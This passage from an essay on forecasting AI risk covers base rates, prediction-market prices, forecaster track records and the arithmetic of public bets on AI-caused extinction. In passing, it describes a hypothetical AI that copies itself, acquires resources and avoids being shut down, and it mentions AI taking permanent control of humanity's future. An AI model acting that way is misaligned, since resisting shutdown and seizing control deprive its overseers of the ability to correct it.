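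The same thing happens when someone applies the rule to many events at once. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a specified outcome occurs, so the price can be read as a rough probability. Its contract "Nothing Ever Happens: 2026" pays out only if none of 13 listed events occurs before the end of the year. The events include Donald Trump leaving the presidency, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a Russian invasion of a NATO country, a magnitude 9 earthquake, and Jeffrey Epstein turning out to be alive.

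Suppose for illustration that each event has a 3 percent chance and that they are independent. Then "it won't happen" is right 97 percent of the time for any one of them, but the chance that none happens is:

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

Someone who says that nothing ever happens would be wrong about one year in three.

On 18 May 2026 the contract traded at about 62 cents, according to Orrery, a site that tracks such markets. If the 13 events were equally likely and independent, that price would imply a chance of about 3.6 percent for each over the remaining seven and a half months of the year. The price was rough, since less than $200 had changed hands in the previous day, and two days earlier it had moved nine points in an hour. The events also aren't independent, since an American invasion of Iran would make the fall of the Iranian regime more likely. If upheavals tend to come together, the chance of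 a year with none is higher than you would get by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one.

Adding up the market prices of unlikely events can also exaggerate the danger. Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, notes that the contract on Christ's return before 2027 traded between 1 and 4 percent for most of the year. Betting against it ties up money until the year ends, while a US Treasury bill would pay about 4 percent a year with much less risk. Few people will therefore bother to push the price down to zero, so the real chance may be close to zero even when the price is 3 percent.

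Long periods have the same effect as long lists. If the chance of AI catastrophe were 0.1 percent every year, "not this year" would be right 99.9 percent of the time, but the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be nearly 10 percent.

### How the rule did on AI

Forecasters have tested the expectation of little change against AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular threats and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to the results that occurred:

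| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000, therefore greatly overstates how wrong they were.

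The same mistake had happened before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict AI progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated it, and did so again in his next contest after seeing the earlier results.

Yet the expectation of little change did well in the tournament as a whole. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. On climate technology, participants expected too much. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024,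 and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The rule worked well for most of the questions but poorly for those about AI, which is a reason to check how a field has been changing before relying on it.

People who expected very fast AI progress have made mistakes too. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

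But their forecasts have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

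### Progress and catastrophe are different questions

People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because a very capable AI might have harmless goals or people might keep it under control. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk.

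*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) examines more closely what sceptics rely on. It reports an eight-week discussion between 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They discussed the chance that, before 2100, AI would cause human extinction or start a collapse lasting at least a million years. That is narrower than AI catastrophe as defined here, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without dying out or collapsing. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 percent and the concerned group's was 20 percent.

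The researchers describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely to them. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would be very hard, that AI systems were unlikely to seek power by default, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. They still expected AI to advance, giving a median 90 percent chance that it would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. The groups differed much more over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

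Those figures give a rough idea of how much a sceptic should change their estimate when AI progress speeds up. If only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, and it has a 90 percent chance of arriving, then an overall risk of 0.12 percent implies a risk of 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.13 percent, if it does arrive. So learning that it will certainly arrive barely changes the estimate. Learning that it will arrive in 2027 should change it more, because that leaves less time to prepare and many more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. How much more depends on the sceptic's other reasons for doubting the risk, which the speed of progress doesn't settle.

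Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change the sceptics' minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An AI that influenced a democratic election on its own would raise it to 1.5 percent. The sceptics start from a low estimate and say beforehand what would raise it, which is a sensible way to use a rule that is almost always right. A rise to 1 percent would also matter in practice, since one sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

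For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people who shared its views would change their minds. The researchers think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable if those people are examining the evidence for themselves. But if they are all waiting for one another to change their minds, they will keep agreeing until the disaster happens, as the queen's advisers did until the volcano erupted.

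## How to read bets on whether AI will end the world

Sceptics often challenge people who fear AI to bet on doom, since someone who risks money has a reason to give their real estimate. A few have accepted. But a bet on extinction works much like a loan, so its terms depend on interest rates and trust as well as the chance of doom.

### Why the sceptic pays first

*Betting on bad futures*, a forum post, uses an example to explain why it is hard to bet on the end of the world. Alice thinks the world will end within about a year, and Bob doesn't. If they agree to settle up afterwards, Alice has to pay Bob if the world survives, but nobody will be left to pay her if it ends. She has no reason to bet, however sure she is.

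The economist Garett Jones offered a solution on Econlib (2012). Bob pays Alice now, and she pays him back with a gain only if the world survives. Jones called such a contract "uninsurance", because Alice collects at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. This is a prepaid bet, and people have made at least three of them about extinction by AI:

| Bet | Sceptic pays now | Other side owes if humans survive | End date |
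|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 |
| Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 |
| Bryan Caplan and Greg Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 |

All three repayments rise with inflation, and all three bets were still open in December 2026.

Caplan, an economist who is proud of never having lost a public bet, gives the full terms of the first bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at the deadline, even if an AI has taken permanent control of their future.

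In 2024, Colbourn thought that AI as capable as people was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million a year. For their bet, Grilo sent his €10,000 straight to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Repayment is due in January 2028 if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. In 2026, Colbourn also accepted a bet on Caplan's terms (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, which spells his name "Colburn").

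### Working out the probability

Each of these bets doubles the sceptic's money. These are nominally even odds, but the real odds also depend on how long the bet runs, because the sceptic could have invested the money instead.

Suppose the sceptic pays 1 euro now and the borrower owes *M* euros if the world survives. Let *G* be the factor by which an invested euro would grow over the same period, after inflation. A debt of *M* at the end is then worth *M*/*G* today. If the borrower thinks the chance of doom is *p*, he expects to repay with probability 1 − *p*, so he gains on average if:

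(1 − *p*) × *M*/*G* < 1, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *G*/*M*

Grilo assumed a real return of 5 percent a year, the average for global stocks from 1900 to 2022. At that rate the break-even points are:

- **Caplan and Yudkowsky, 13 years:** *G* = 1.05¹³ ≈ 1.89, so *p* must exceed 1 − 1.89/2, or about 6 percent.
- **Grilo and Colbourn, 3.67 years:** *G* = 1.05³·⁶⁷ ≈ 1.20, so *p* must exceed 1 − 1.20/2, or about 40 percent.

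Caplan's bet with Colbourn also doubles Caplan's money in under four years, so it too makes sense for Colbourn only if he sees at least about a 40 percent chance of never having to repay. He put his chance of never having to repay Grilo at about 50 percent, which fits these terms.

The result for the 13-year bet depends heavily on the assumed return. Caplan describes it as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent a year. At that rate, $100 doubles in 13 years when invested, so the bet would have been fair to Yudkowsky even if he thought doom was impossible. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan.

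The 6 percent figure is the lowest estimate at which Yudkowsky would gain on average, not necessarily his own estimate. He also had another motive. Commenting under Caplan's original post, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by betting him that the world would end. He wrote that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

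### Why sceptics can't get long odds

Suppose a sceptic gives doom a 0.1 percent chance and a worrier gives it 10 percent. If both could collect their winnings, the worrier would bet $1 to win anything over $9, and the sceptic would bet up to $999 to win $1. They could agree on almost any odds in between.

A prepaid bet gives them a much narrower range of terms to agree on. If money grows by a factor of 1.2 over the term, as in Grilo's calculation, the sceptic wants back at least 1.2/0.999, or about 1.20 times his stake, and the worrier will repay at most 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33 times. On a stake of €10,000, the repayment must fall between about €12,010 and €13,330. The sceptic can make at most about €1,330 more than the €12,000 he would have had by investing the money, and he risks losing his whole stake if the worrier doesn't pay.

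The range is narrow because money can change hands only if the world survives. The two people's estimates of the chance of doom differ by a factor of 100, but their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.9 percent and 90 percent, differ by a factor of only 1.11.

A pessimist can offer long odds only if they are close to certain. One of Caplan's readers says he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world is not destroyed. Even if the $10 would have tripled before the bet is settled, Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance that he has to pay is below 3 percent.

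### How to test a forecast of 10 percent

The factor of 1.11 is also the likelihood ratio for survival, because the world is 99.9 percent likely to survive to the end of the term on the sceptic's view and 90 percent likely on the worrier's. If it does survive, someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should raise their probability for the sceptic's view from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

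This partly answers Mueller's complaint that people who say 10 percent can claim afterwards to have been 90 percent right. He is right that survival would hardly discredit them, but it would count slightly against their forecast, so they couldn't claim it as a success. It would also give little support to anyone who had said 0.1 percent.

A set of many forecasts can test a forecaster's accuracy much better than a single forecast can. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of 50 unrelated events, about five should happen. If the forecaster was right, the chance that none would happen was 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. If the true figure was 0.1 percent each, that chance was about 95 percent. So if none happens, the likelihood ratio is about 185 to 1 against the forecaster, which is very strong evidence that the 10 percent estimates were too high.

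Nobody can make 50 independent forecasts of human extinction, so forecasters have to be tested on other events. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives little reason to think that those who do well on such events are also better at forecasting extinction. A 10 percent estimate may also be too vague to test. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI lab can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses it that way might just as easily have said 5 or 20 percent.

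The forecaster Thomas Kwa suggested a cleverer wager in a discussion with Grilo about nuclear war. He would put up $2 against Grilo's $98 that Grilo would one day raise his own estimate of extinction by nuclear war by a factor of 50. Either could win the bet without a war. If Grilo's estimates are consistent, the odds are fair or better for him. Suppose he thought he had a 1 in 20 chance of one day finding the risk 50 times higher. His estimate today should then already be at least 50/20, or 2.5 times, what he says it is. To be consistent, he must put the chance of such a change at no more than 1 in 50.

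By the same reasoning, a sceptic who puts the chance that AI will end the world at 0.1 percent should see at most a 1 in 10 chance that his estimate will ever reach 1 percent, and he could bet on that. The drawback is that he decides whether his estimate has changed, and he would lose money by admitting that it had.

### Trust, loans and publicity

The break-even formula assumes that the borrower will repay. Jones thought repayment was the hard part, and suggested that someone who borrowed $1 for 12 years might promise to repay $2 with collateral but perhaps $4 without it. In the example of the sceptic and the worrier, a 10 percent chance of default is enough to rule out any terms that suit both.

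Believing in doom also makes someone a risky borrower. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* pointed out that Alice will have spent everything by the date she expects the world to end, so Bob would be foolish to lend to her. Others replied that she could work to pay off the debt, or pledge a house she could go on living in. Colbourn looked into pledging his house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him the contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He could instead lock up the €20,000 repayment in advance to receive €10,000, but then he could simply have given his own money to PauseAI.

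Grilo allowed for default. Full repayment would return twice his stake, but he needed only 1.20 times his stake, so he could accept as little as 60 percent of what he was owed, on average. He expected about 90 percent. Part of the generous repayment was therefore a charge for risk, as with any unsecured loan.

One commenter told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet even given his own beliefs, because he could borrow €10,000 elsewhere and repay about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him, since he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 percent a year, but the rate could rise and he might lose his collateral. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

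He bet mainly to show publicly that he was serious, and because he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. The second reason can justify the bet even for someone who expects no doom. At a real return of 5 percent, his debt was worth about €16,700 when he made the bet, even if he was certain to pay it. Someone who values a €10,000 donation to PauseAI more than €16,700 of their own money should accept such a bet.

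Another commenter thought such bets were slightly harmful because people present them as tests of belief when they really want publicity. That seems fair. Colbourn's bet is good evidence that he is worried, and he said openly why he made it, but the 40 percent threshold doesn't measure how worried he is.

### Do believers act on their beliefs?

Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that people who took the view seriously would obviously do so.

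The charge is stronger against people who think doom is more likely. If money grows by a factor of 1.2 over the term of the loan, someone who gives doom a 90 percent chance within that term should be willing to repay up to 12 times what they borrow, so almost any loan would look cheap. Someone who gives it 10 percent should repay at most 1.33 times, which over 3.67 years comes to about 8 percent a year after inflation. Many personal loans cost more than that. This person also expects a 90 percent chance of having to face the debt, and the pleasure of spending more now may not make up for it. So Caplan has a point about people who are nearly certain of imminent doom, but not about most of those who give it 10 percent.

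Even people who are nearly certain of doom may not want to spend their last years on borrowed money. They may care about their creditors, or prefer to spend what they have on preventing the disaster. When a commenter suggested that Colbourn could rationally spend the money and default, he answered that he would not do so even if he put the chance of doom at 90 percent, and that this kind of short-term selfishness was causing the danger. *You can't really bet on doom* argues that a small prepaid bet is a weak signal because many people are bad at saving and would like money early. It advises believers to put much of their time and money into whatever they think might save humanity.

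Some people who worry that AI will end the world do change how they live. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, reports that Nate Soares no longer saves for retirement. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* still does, but spends more freely, donates only to reducing the risk of extinction, and has moved to a career in AI. Changing career is a much bigger commitment than a $100 bet, and saving for retirement is sensible for someone who thinks they will probably live to need the money.

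Caplan's charge is about sincerity, so it has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Plenty of smokers believe that smoking is dangerous.

### Bets that both sides can collect

People who want a clearer test can bet on events that leave both bettors alive. Grilo (2025) describes such a bet in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*. Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if US unemployment averages more than 8 percent in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Neither pays until January 2028.

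Manheim gains on average if the chance of such unemployment is above one in three. He said the bet was close to fair by his own estimate, so it is unusually easy to tell that he put the chance near one in three. But his reasons included pessimism about American economic policy as well as faster progress in AI, so he might win because of an ordinary recession.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is closer to the dispute over AI. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky thinks he would have lost the same bet in every earlier 20-year period, so he is openly betting against the base rate.

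Karnofsky gains on average if the chance of such an upheaval is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17 percent. Nobody has to pay in advance, because both men could survive a disaster that halved the economy and still settle the bet. If either dies first, nobody pays, but a backup judge will still name the winner. The bet's weakness is that a boom and a collapse both count. Karnofsky hasn't decided which is more likely, and his acceptance doesn't show how much of his 17 percent or more he assigns to a collapse.

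A larger bet from August 2026 is about economic growth rather than disaster. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. The odds imply a 20 percent chance of this happening. The parties rely on each other's reputations for payment.

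Bets on AI's abilities can be settled much sooner. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan compared the enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria and bet the researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, according to *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan admitted he was surprised and dismayed, but he still scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, which is a separate question.
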